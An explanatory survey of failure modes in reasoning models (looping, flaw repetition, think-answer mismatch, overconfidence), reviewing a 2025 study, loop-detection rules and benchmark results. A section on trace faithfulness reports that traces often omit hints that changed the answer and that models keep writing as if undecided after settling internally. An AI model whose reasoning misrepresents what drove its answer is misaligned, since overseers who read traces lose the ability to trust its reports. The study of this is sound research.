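# Failure modes of metacognition in reasoning models: looping, think-answer mismatch and overconfidence

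## What it means for a reasoning model to monitor its own thinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a thinking trace or trace, before the final answer it gives the user. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are early and well-known examples. Traces can run to thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured about 11,000 tokens per problem for one mid-sized model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems for school students.

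A good part of a reasoning model's thinking text is about the thinking itself. The model writes that it should check a step, that a result looks doubtful, or that it has enough to answer. Psychologists use the term metacognition for judging and steering one's own thinking. In reasoning models, it often goes wrong. A model may repeat a flawed step many times, give a final answer that contradicts its reasoning, or state a confidence well above its accuracy.

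### How a trace and an answer come about

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step the network takes in all the text so far, including the question, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model then draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

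$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature sets how randomly a model draws its next token. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. The first token has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature matters when measuring self-monitoring because different settings can give different estimates of the same model's confidence, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metacognition in LLMs*.

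This procedure produces both the trace and the final answer. A special marker closes the trace, and the text after it counts as the answer. No separate component compares the answer with the trace, or a new step with an old one. When they agree, it is because the network learned to make later text fit earlier text. Any mistakes are part of that earlier text, so every later token depends on them too.

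### Three training routes

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model using one or both of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples of long thinking traces. Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards lets the model produce its own traces and rewards it when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) groups models by which of these methods their developers used and links the methods to how often the models fail.

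Most flagship models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning (RL). The SFT stage, often called a cold start, trains the model to write long traces, and RL then selects for traces that end in correct answers. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's developers found that RL alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages, and that a cold start fixed this.

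Some developers skip the cold start and train with RL alone, as they did for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B. Yao and colleagues describe such models mainly as intermediate products, useful for generating traces to train other models.

The SFT-only route usually means distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. This takes much less computation than RL. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were trained this way, and many experiments use them because they are free to download and cheap to run.

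None of this training directly scores the quality of a check. SFT trains the student to reproduce the teacher's "wait, let me check" whether or not the check helped. RL with verifiable rewards scores the final answer. A check that catches an error makes a reward more likely, so RL can strengthen useful checking, but a pointless check followed by a correct answer gets the same reward.

Part of this ability seems to predate reasoning training. Hu and colleagues survey evidence that base models already have patterns of internal activity linked to backtracking (returning to an earlier step to try something else), and that later training mostly reshapes these patterns. Researchers disagree about what the resulting reflection achieves. Some credit it with keeping the reasoning from collapsing. Others find that it mostly confirms an answer the model has already written, though models trained on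 traces that contain reflection get more problems right at the first attempt.

### An object level and a meta level

The standard account of metacognition comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided a cognitive system into two levels. The object level does the task, and the meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing and uses that model to direct it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow from the meta level to the object level, and it can start an action, let it continue or end it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Speaking brings in no information, so a system that controls its own work also needs a way to monitor it.

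One of their experiments shows how the two depend on each other. They told students to study a set of items until they were sure they could recall all of them in a test. The students then recalled 49%. They had stopped studying when they felt ready, so control followed their judgement, but they had overestimated how much they would recall.

A model may also receive accurate signals about its errors and change nothing, or it may apply a blanket policy, such as double-checking every answer, without telling right answers from wrong ones. Monitoring and control are coupled only when the model's actions follow its judgements. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) presents a test for language models based on this separation between monitoring and control.

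Recent models monitor their own thinking accurately but do little to control it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to estimate their chance of success on each problem, once before solving it and once after. Higher estimates went with higher accuracy, but models did not consistently think for longer when their estimates were low. The researchers then added an external controller that used the two estimates to decide whether the model should try again. With this controller, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, rose from 48.3% to 56.9% on a set of 1,859 questions.

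Some of that gain comes from extra computation, since the controlled model made 2.4 attempts per question on average. But making four attempts at every question and merging them without the confidence figures reached only 53.7% and used nearly twice as much computation, so the figures evidently carried information that the model had not used. They separated easy questions from hard ones, but did not reliably identify the best of several attempts at the same question. The controller had also first learned how to interpret each model's figures from 100 questions with known answers, which a model working alone does not have.

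In an ordinary reasoning model, one network handles both levels, writing the calculation and the remarks about it. Dong and colleagues argue that this design hinders self-monitoring, and they add a second language model as the meta level to look for wrong steps, loops, stalled progress and needless changes of strategy. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, with about a third fewer tokens. This is evidence that a second model helps, but it does not show that a single network cannot monitor itself.

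All these words describe behaviour when applied to language models. "Monitoring" means that a model's outputs or internal states carry information about whether its work is correct, and "control" means that its later text changes accordingly. Neither term implies that the model experiences anything, including doubt. Liu and colleagues note that metacognition does not presuppose consciousness, and that many authors use "metacognition" loosely for any reflection and revision.

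### Where monitoring should act

Take an invented example. A model has to multiply 48 by 27 and say how confident it is. The trace runs:

> 48 × 27 is 48 × 20 plus 48 × 7. 48 × 20 = 960. 48 × 7 = 326. The total is 1286.
>
> Wait, let me check. Seven 48s make 326, and 326 added to 960 is 1286.
>
> Let me try another way. 50 × 27 = 1350, and 2 × 27 = 54, so the result is 1350 − 54 = 1296. Then 48 × 7 must be 336, and the answer is 1296.
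>
> Let me verify. 1350 − 54 = 1296. Let me verify. 1350 − 54 = 1296. Let me verify. 1350 − 54 = 1296.

The final answer reads: "1286. I am 99% confident."

The first mistake is 48 × 7 = 326, where the product should be 336. Monitoring should catch this before the model uses the product in the sum. When the model checks its work, it misses the error because it restates the wrong product in new words and adds it up again. This is flaw repetition, in which repeated attempts differ in wording but follow the same faulty line of thought. The model finally finds the error by changing its method, which is an act of control.

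The model should stop once it has reached 1296 and confirmed it with an independent calculation. Instead it enters a loop, a stretch of trace that repeats the same text or the same step without progress. It then gives 1286 as its final answer, although the trace has rejected that number. This is a think-answer mismatch, in which the final answer differs from the conclusion of the trace. Monitoring could still have helped at the last step, when the model stated its confidence, since a low figure would at least have warned the user.

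In the same example, the model could also have failed by abandoning a right answer, if it had found 1296 first and then reasoned its way to 1286. Or it could have switched back and forth between the two answers, writing 1286 again just after calling it wrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this answer thrashing.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Monitoring or control? | What an observer sees |
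|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed wrong step | The model makes a mistake and builds on it | Monitoring | An error in the trace and no correction |
| Flaw repetition | New attempts follow the same faulty line of thought | Both: the check finds nothing and the method stays the same | Differently worded attempts with the same mistake |
| Loop | The same text or step recurs without progress | Mainly control | Near-identical passages, one after another |
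| Overthinking | The model goes on working when it could already answer | Control | Further checks that change nothing |
| Abandoned right answer | The model replaces a correct result with a wrong one | Monitoring | The correct result in mid-trace, a wrong one at the end |
| Think-answer mismatch | The final answer departs from the conclusion of the trace | Control | One result in the trace, another in the answer |
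| Answer thrashing | The model swings between two answers and often writes one it has just recognised as wrong | Control | Alternating answers, with remarks that one is wrong |
| Overconfidence | Confidence is higher on average than accuracy | Monitoring | Many wrong answers with high stated confidence |

The third column is a judgement about where the fault most probably lies. A model that loops may fail to detect the repetition, or may detect it and continue anyway. Overthinking is similarly ambiguous. Hu and colleagues class it as a failure of control and stopping, but cite work in which the models' internal states held usable information about correctness while the trace continued. The surveys by Liu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues both group flaw repetition, think-answer mismatch and overconfidence as the typical failures, but both take this grouping largely from Yao and colleagues,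 so its basis is narrow.

Unlike the other failures, overconfidence cannot be identified from a single trace, because even a model with accurate confidence should be wrong on about one in a hundred of the answers it gives 99% confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

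### A trace is not a report

Most of the table depends on reading traces, which are text the model produces and may not describe the computation behind the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information on which the model relied. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful case as one where information goes from the question to the trace and from the trace to the answer. But the model still has access to the question while it writes the answer, so information can also go directly from the question to the answer. When it does, the trace may look sensible without having affected the answer.

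A common test plants a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researcher looks for any mention of it in the trace. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) with 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work cited by Young found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but under every method, traces often left out a hint that had changed the answer.

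Traces can also lag behind the model's internal state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal states, on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the probes could detect the final answer long before the trace revealed it, while the models kept writing as if the question were still open. On hard science questions, the reasoning looked much more genuine. For both kinds of question, backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost only in responses where the probes registered a large shift towards another answer. So remarks in a trace carry some information about the model's internal state, at least when they announce a change of course. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites supporting findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them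 to get the answer right.

These measurements date from the first months of 2026 or earlier and leave out the models that developers have released since the summer.

Nelson and Narens faced the same problem when studying people. They treated introspective reports as data to be explained, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope's distortions instead of trusting the view. In the multiplication above, anyone can verify that the trace ends with 1296 and the final answer is 1286. Any claim that the model "noticed" its error is a hypothesis, and testing it requires more than reading the trace, such as using a probe or editing the trace to see whether the answer changes.

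## The 2025 study that linked the three failures to training

Yao and colleagues published their study of flaw repetition, think-answer mismatch and overconfidence in May 2025. They wanted to explain why two developers had reported conflicting results. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 did better on factual questions than its non-reasoning predecessor, but OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 invented facts more often than the model before it. Both models write long traces, so long thinking alone could not explain the difference, and Yao and colleagues looked for the cause in training.

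The 2025 study used released models because its researchers could not afford to train large ones. It paired 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and grouped the pairs by training method.

Every model answered questions from two benchmarks. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, and TriviaQA is an older and much easier set of trivia questions. Qwen3-14B, for instance, answered 62.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 5.2% of the SimpleQA questions. The language model Qwen3-32B graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions allowed hedging and guessing as long as the answer contained the right fact and nothing that contradicted it.

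### Accuracy by training route

All four models trained with SFT and then RL improved on both benchmarks. GLM-Z1-32B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rose from 68.1% to 70.8% on TriviaQA, and Qwen3-32B rose from 61.1% to 65.1%.

All three RL-only models lost accuracy on TriviaQA. DeepMath-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems, fell from 54.5% to 34.4%. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 53.9% to 15.5%.

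Results for the SFT-only models were mixed, but most got worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B dropped from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA. Qwen3-14B lost 2.6 points on SimpleQA and gained 1.7 on TriviaQA, so its average barely changed. Yao and colleagues also report nearly all of the TriviaQA figures for the other five models as results of a different experiment, which causes a problem discussed below.

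A model's accuracy can fall without the model inventing more facts, because it also gets no credit for replying "I don't know" or for never finishing its trace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows one way to separate these cases. The study ran the same model at two levels of reasoning effort and selected the questions on which only one of the two answers was a hallucination. It then checked whether the other answer was correct or an abstention.

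Unfinished answers matter especially for models that loop. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) treats a comparison between thinking and non-thinking models as meaningful only if both give usable answers at similar rates. A fall as steep as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's could come partly from answers the grader could not use.

### How many wrong answers showed each failure

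Yao and colleagues collected wrong answers from one model per route and used Qwen3-32B to judge whether each output showed flaw repetition or a think-answer mismatch. The table gives the share of wrong answers with each failure.

| Training route | Model | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | GLM-Z1-32B | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
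| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| SFT only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Flaw repetition was more common in the RL-only and SFT-only models than in the model trained with both stages, on both benchmarks. Mismatches were rare in all the models, and only the RL-only model had a clearly higher rate. On SimpleQA, the SFT-only model had the same mismatch rate as the model with both stages.

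Yao and colleagues call the two failures important causes of hallucination in RL-only and SFT-only models, but the counts support a weaker claim. At most 22.4% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong SimpleQA answers showed either failure, so more than three quarters showed neither.

The two behaviours can explain only part of the lost accuracy. DeepMath-Zero failed on 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions, and at most 19% of those failures, or about 12% of all the questions, involved either behaviour. Even if the model would otherwise have answered every one of those questions correctly, about 8 of the 20 lost percentage points would remain unexplained.

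The three models used to compare training routes also differ in other ways. GLM-Z1-32B has more than four times as many parameters as the other two and comes from a different family, so its low rates might reflect its size or its base model. It is also unclear which SFT-only model Yao and colleagues used, because they name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in their description of the method but list the 7B version in the table.

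Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the only judge and acknowledge that it may have introduced its own bias. It was also one of the SFT-then-RL models whose accuracy they measured. They add that two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, showed neither failure. These models could not show mismatches by definition, because they produce no reasoning trace for an answer to contradict.

### The Targaryen quotation and the Red Hot Peppers

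Yao and colleagues illustrate flaw repetition with a question about the television series *House of the Dragon*. It asks what Daemon Targaryen said to Rhaenyra about living in fear in the fourth episode. DeepMath-Zero repeatedly wrote a line beginning "Life is a game of fear", with slightly different lead-ins in which Daemon "says", "says to Rhaenyra" or "tells Rhaenyra" the line. The model never checked the line or tried a different one, and it kept going without reaching a valid answer.

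This trace could equally be called a loop or a flaw repetition, because the wording hardly changes. Yao and colleagues' definition covers both, since it requires only that the repeated thoughts have similar meanings. A count of repeated word sequences would detect the repetition in this trace but could miss an error that the model restates in new words. The definition also assumes that the model knows the right answer and fails to retrieve it before running out of space, but the trace cannot show whether DeepMath-Zero ever learned the line.

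For think-answer mismatch, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band. In its trace, the model proposed Freddie Keppard, wrote that it was not fully sure, considered someone else, and settled on Keppard. The final answer named Fred Hager instead and left out the doubt, so a user who read only the answer would have seen a confident statement.

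Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band's founder was the pianist Jelly Roll Morton. The example is still a mismatch, because the answer contradicts the trace. However, the names in the trace and the answer were both wrong, so the example does not show a model reasoning its way to the truth and then giving a wrong answer. More generally, a mismatch rate does not measure how often the trace was right, so it cannot show how many correct answers were lost to mismatches.

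### Confidence from ten sampled answers

Yao and colleagues then asked whether the models that hallucinated more were also worse at gauging their own accuracy. They did not ask for a stated percentage. They put each question to the model ten times, took the most frequent answer and treated the level of agreement as confidence. If $a$ is the most frequent answer and $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$, then

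$$P(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_i = a), \qquad N = 10$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. If seven of the ten answers are Keppard, the model's confidence in Keppard is 0.7. The study again used Qwen3-32B to extract the answers and compare them with the reference.

The resulting ECE values on TriviaQA were as follows. Lower is better.

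| Training route | Reasoning model | Non-reasoning counterpart | Reasoning model's ECE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | GLM-Z1-32B | 0.146 | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 0.114 | 0.156 | +0.042 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B | 0.110 | 0.183 | +0.073 |
| SFT only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.112 | 0.127 | +0.015 |

The direction of each change fits the claim that SFT followed by RL improves calibration and that either stage alone damages it. But changes in accuracy could produce part of this pattern even if the model's self-monitoring stayed the same. If a model's ten answers agree as often as before but are wrong more often, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which RL narrowed the gap by raising accuracy but did not fix the underlying calibration problem.

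Qwen3-14B does not fit this explanation or the proposed link with hallucination. It had the largest increase in ECE, although its accuracy on TriviaQA rose slightly. Its answers probably became more uniform without becoming much more accurate.

Sampling settings may also have affected the results. Yao and colleagues ran the distilled DeepSeek models at a temperature of 0.6 and Qwen2.5 at 0.7, with different cut-offs for improbable tokens. These settings could explain part of the small difference for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

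The link between the two behaviours and poor calibration is indirect. Only GLM-Z1-32B and DeepMath-Zero appear in both sets of measurements. A direct test would check whether answers that follow a flaw repetition or a mismatch have higher agreement than their accuracy justifies.

### The table of probe accuracies

When a model's agreement-based confidence is poor, the model may have lost the information about whether it is likely to be right, or its internal state may still contain that information even though its answers don't reflect it. Yao and colleagues used probes to try to find out which. They trained a classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the question, before any thinking, to predict whether the answer would be correct. They used TriviaQA questions and held out 20% for testing.

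| Training route | Reasoning model | Published probe accuracy, non-reasoning counterpart | Published probe accuracy, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| SFT only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 47.2% |

Yao and colleagues concluded that RL-only and SFT-only training destroys the information inside the model. However, nearly every figure in this table equals the same model's TriviaQA accuracy. The success rates of a probe and a model measure different things, so there is no reason for them to agree to a tenth of a percentage point across several models.

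The low values are implausible for a working probe. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered about 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would score about 84.5%, while one that always predicted "correct" would score 15.5%, the published figure. Either the probes learned nothing and always predicted "correct", or the table contains the wrong numbers. Neither explanation supports the claim that the information is gone.

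Later work with Qwen3-14B, the model with the largest rise in ECE, also casts doubt on that claim. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) presents a probe-based training method that lowered the model's ECE on TriviaQA to 0.031 using SFT alone. This suggests that the model's internal states hold useful information about its accuracy, but doesn't prove it, because a model can also reach a low ECE by stating its average accuracy for every answer.

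Yao and colleagues also considered whether some models hallucinated because training had changed them so much that they forgot facts. They measured the average absolute difference between each reasoning model's parameters and those of its base model. GLM-Z1-32B had changed most, by about 0.0115 per parameter, yet it hallucinated relatively little. DeepMath-Zero had changed by only about 0.00004, yet it lost 20 points on TriviaQA. They take such results as evidence against the forgetting explanation. In their conclusion, they suggest that the *smaller* changes in SFT-only and RL-only models may explain the hallucination, but their data are too limited to support this.

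### Later tests of the link with training

Later papers sometimes omit the qualification to the study's main finding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites the study among work that consistently finds more hallucination in reasoning models, although all four models in the study with both training stages had improved. Hu and colleagues correctly report the difference between training routes and note that researchers still disagree about the effect of the complete pipeline.

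The study's most serious weakness is its lack of controlled training, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Developers who choose different routes also choose different data, rewards and training lengths, so *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes the 12 pairs as a comparison of complete pipelines. Yu, Li and colleagues examined 58 sources, and none established that a single training or inference change, with everything else held equal, improved reasoning while making factual answers less reliable. The question remains open, since few experiments were designed to answer it.

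Studies have found both harmful and helpful effects of RL. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* reports that RL aimed at reasoning significantly increases hallucination. Its theoretical analysis attributes this partly to unstable training signals and to rewards that can push a model towards a wrong solution. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes RL that rewards correct recall of facts. With this training, TriviaQA accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 54.9% to 65.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 63.5% to 69.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but SimpleQA scores barely changed.

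Qwen2.5-7B is also the base of DeepMath-Zero, whose accuracy on TriviaQA collapsed after RL on mathematics. Skipping the SFT stage therefore cannot always be harmful. The tasks used in RL seem to matter, but the recall experiments trained models to answer directly, so they do not show how RL affects long traces.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, ran the kind of controlled comparison Yao and colleagues had called for. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one with SFT on a teacher's traces, one with RL, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own traces and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token. They measured confidence using the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens.

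Li and colleagues measured how often, before any reasoning, a model gave higher confidence to a problem it went on to solve than to one it failed, where 0.5 is chance. The RL model scored lowest, at 0.32, against 0.53 for the SFT model and 0.59 for the original model. This gives some support to the idea that RL disrupts confidence at the end of the question, where Yao and colleagues had placed their probes. But a score well below chance means the RL model tended to be more confident on the problems it failed, so its confidence still carried useful information.

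The order changed when Li and colleagues measured confidence after reasoning. They sampled many traces per problem, kept the most confident tenth and took a vote among their answers. Compared with a vote among all traces, this raised the RL model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% and lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. Whether RL had damaged the model's confidence therefore depended on when the researchers measured it. The experiment did not test SFT followed by RL, the training route that Yao and colleagues found to be best.

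The claim that SFT alone harms calibration now looks weaker. *Know When You're Wrong* compares SFT and RL on identical data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and finds better calibration after SFT, with an average ECE of 0.034. This evidence is limited because the SFT model learned partly from its own correct traces, whereas a distilled model imitates a teacher whose knowledge may exceed its own. The paper also reports that Qwen3 models had already gone through RL, so the experiment tests SFT after RL. Yao and colleagues had classified Qwen3-14B as SFT-only, which shows that such labels can be uncertain when researchers rely on released models.

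Researchers can avoid mismatched training by switching thinking on and off within one model. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) does this with Qwen3 models of several sizes on TriviaQA. Thinking corrected some wrong answers and made some right answers wrong. Its effect on factual accuracy depends on the balance between the two, which an overall score does not show.

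*PhantomBench* (2026), a test about things that do not exist, finds more hallucination in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones. But hallucination does not rise steadily with more thinking. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. At medium and high effort, its traces also tended to exceed the token limit, so unfinished answers complicate this newer model's results as well.

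## How loops are counted and how common they are

Traces sometimes hit the token limit because the model has started to loop. Published loop rates for open reasoning models run from 0% to 92%, partly because researchers count different things. Some count verbatim repetition of a sentence or line. Others count numerical loops, where the model repeats the same digits, such as 142857142857 in a decimal expansion. A few count repetition of meaning, such as the flaw repetition that Yao and colleagues measured.

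### Rules for detecting a loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) occurs in it at least 20 times.

The line "Let me verify. 1350 − 54 = 1296." from the multiplication example above has eight words if numbers and symbols count as words, so a run of 30 words covers almost four copies of it. The model must write the line 23 times in a row to produce 20 occurrences of the same run. The example trace has only three copies, so it would not count as a loop.

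The rule also misses some endless text. A model that endlessly writes "Try n = 1. No. Try n = 2. No." never repeats a 30-gram, because the number keeps changing. *Right On Q* (2026) gives human labellers a definition that covers this case. A response is looping if one unit of text recurs at least about eight times in a row, or for about 1,000 characters, with at most trivial changes such as a counter. Redoing a derivation in different words does not count, even if it is unproductive. Labels for AIME responses agreed well with this definition in use, with a κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

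Liquid AI, a company that develops small models, uses a looser automatic rule of four repeats over at least 60 characters. The "Let me verify" line would therefore become a loop after 4, 8 or 23 copies, depending on the rule. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) also requires the response to run to the token limit, so a model that repeats itself and then recovers does not count as looping.

A very loose definition of looping can include useful work. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a response as looping if it contains more than 20 self-correction phrases, a repeated step heading or more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. Qwen3-8B met this definition in 56.8% of its responses to AIME 2025 problems, and those responses were correct more often than the rest (25.9% against 16.1%). Accuracy this low suggests that the model ran without its thinking mode, so the rate is weak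 evidence about looping in long traces.

Loops that repeat the same reasoning in different words are the hardest to count. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues examined, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It did this five more times. A search for identical text would probably miss all of it. Later in the trace, the model repeated a single line of sums and never moved on, which the 30-gram rule would catch.

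*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines loops as repeated returns to a point already identified as wrong in the trace. It reports them in a substantial fraction of failed AIME 2025 traces, and less often in larger models. The count covers only failed traces, so it does not give a rate for all responses.

### Loop rates on AIME problems

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They did not use a repetition penalty, a common setting that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. The table gives the percentage of responses that looped at a temperature of zero, counted by their rule and two variants of it.

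| Model | 10-gram, 10 times | 30-gram, 20 times (main rule) | 30-gram, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 76% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 49% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72% | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | not reported | 54% | 41% |
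| Phi-4-reasoning | not reported | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | not reported | 45% | 42% |

The loosest rule raises the measured looping rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only this rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing the same algebraic expression. Small changes to the main rule had little effect on the rate.

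Pipis and colleagues say that variants close to their main rule don't change the order of the models by how much they loop. This is true within the Qwen group and within the OpenThinker group, but not when the two groups are compared. For example, the 32B distilled Qwen model loops more than OpenThinker3-1.5B under the main rule but less with a threshold of 60 repeats.

Distilled students looped far more than their teacher. QwQ-32B, which generated the training traces for both OpenThinker3 models, looped in 4% of responses, while the smaller student looped in 30%. A student that learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues treat the gap as a clue to what causes looping.

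Models also looped more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each of the four exams by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

The two Phi-4 models, from Microsoft, showed the opposite pattern. They often found the answer, began to present it and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". They reached that stage more often on easy problems. A model can therefore loop without being stuck on the mathematics.

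These rates come from greedy decoding, but most developers recommend a higher temperature for reasoning models to avoid loops, and in this study looping largely disappeared as temperature rose. Greedy decoding also tends to produce much the same text each time, so the 20 samples per problem add little information and the rates are based mainly on 60 problems. However, Pipis and colleagues found the same patterns for the Qwen and OpenThinker models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

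### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark built to provoke loops. It has 700 items, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which approximates a root in repeated steps. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, path planning, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and logical paradoxes. The model is instructed to write out every step.

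Duan and colleagues count numerical loops and statement loops separately. A numerical loop is a cycle of digits that fills more than 500 tokens. A statement loop is a group of sentences that recurs more than a set number of times. The table shows some results for open models at temperature 0.6.

| Type | Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
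| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Reasoning | Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Reasoning | Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Base | Qwen3-8B-base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Base | Qwen3-14B-base | 20.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
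| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |

Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. All 12 open reasoning models in the study had rates above 4%, while no base or instruction-tuned model exceeded 3%. Qwen3-8B had about six times as many statement loops as its base model. Numerical loops were about equally common in all three types of model, so reasoning training does not seem to cause them.

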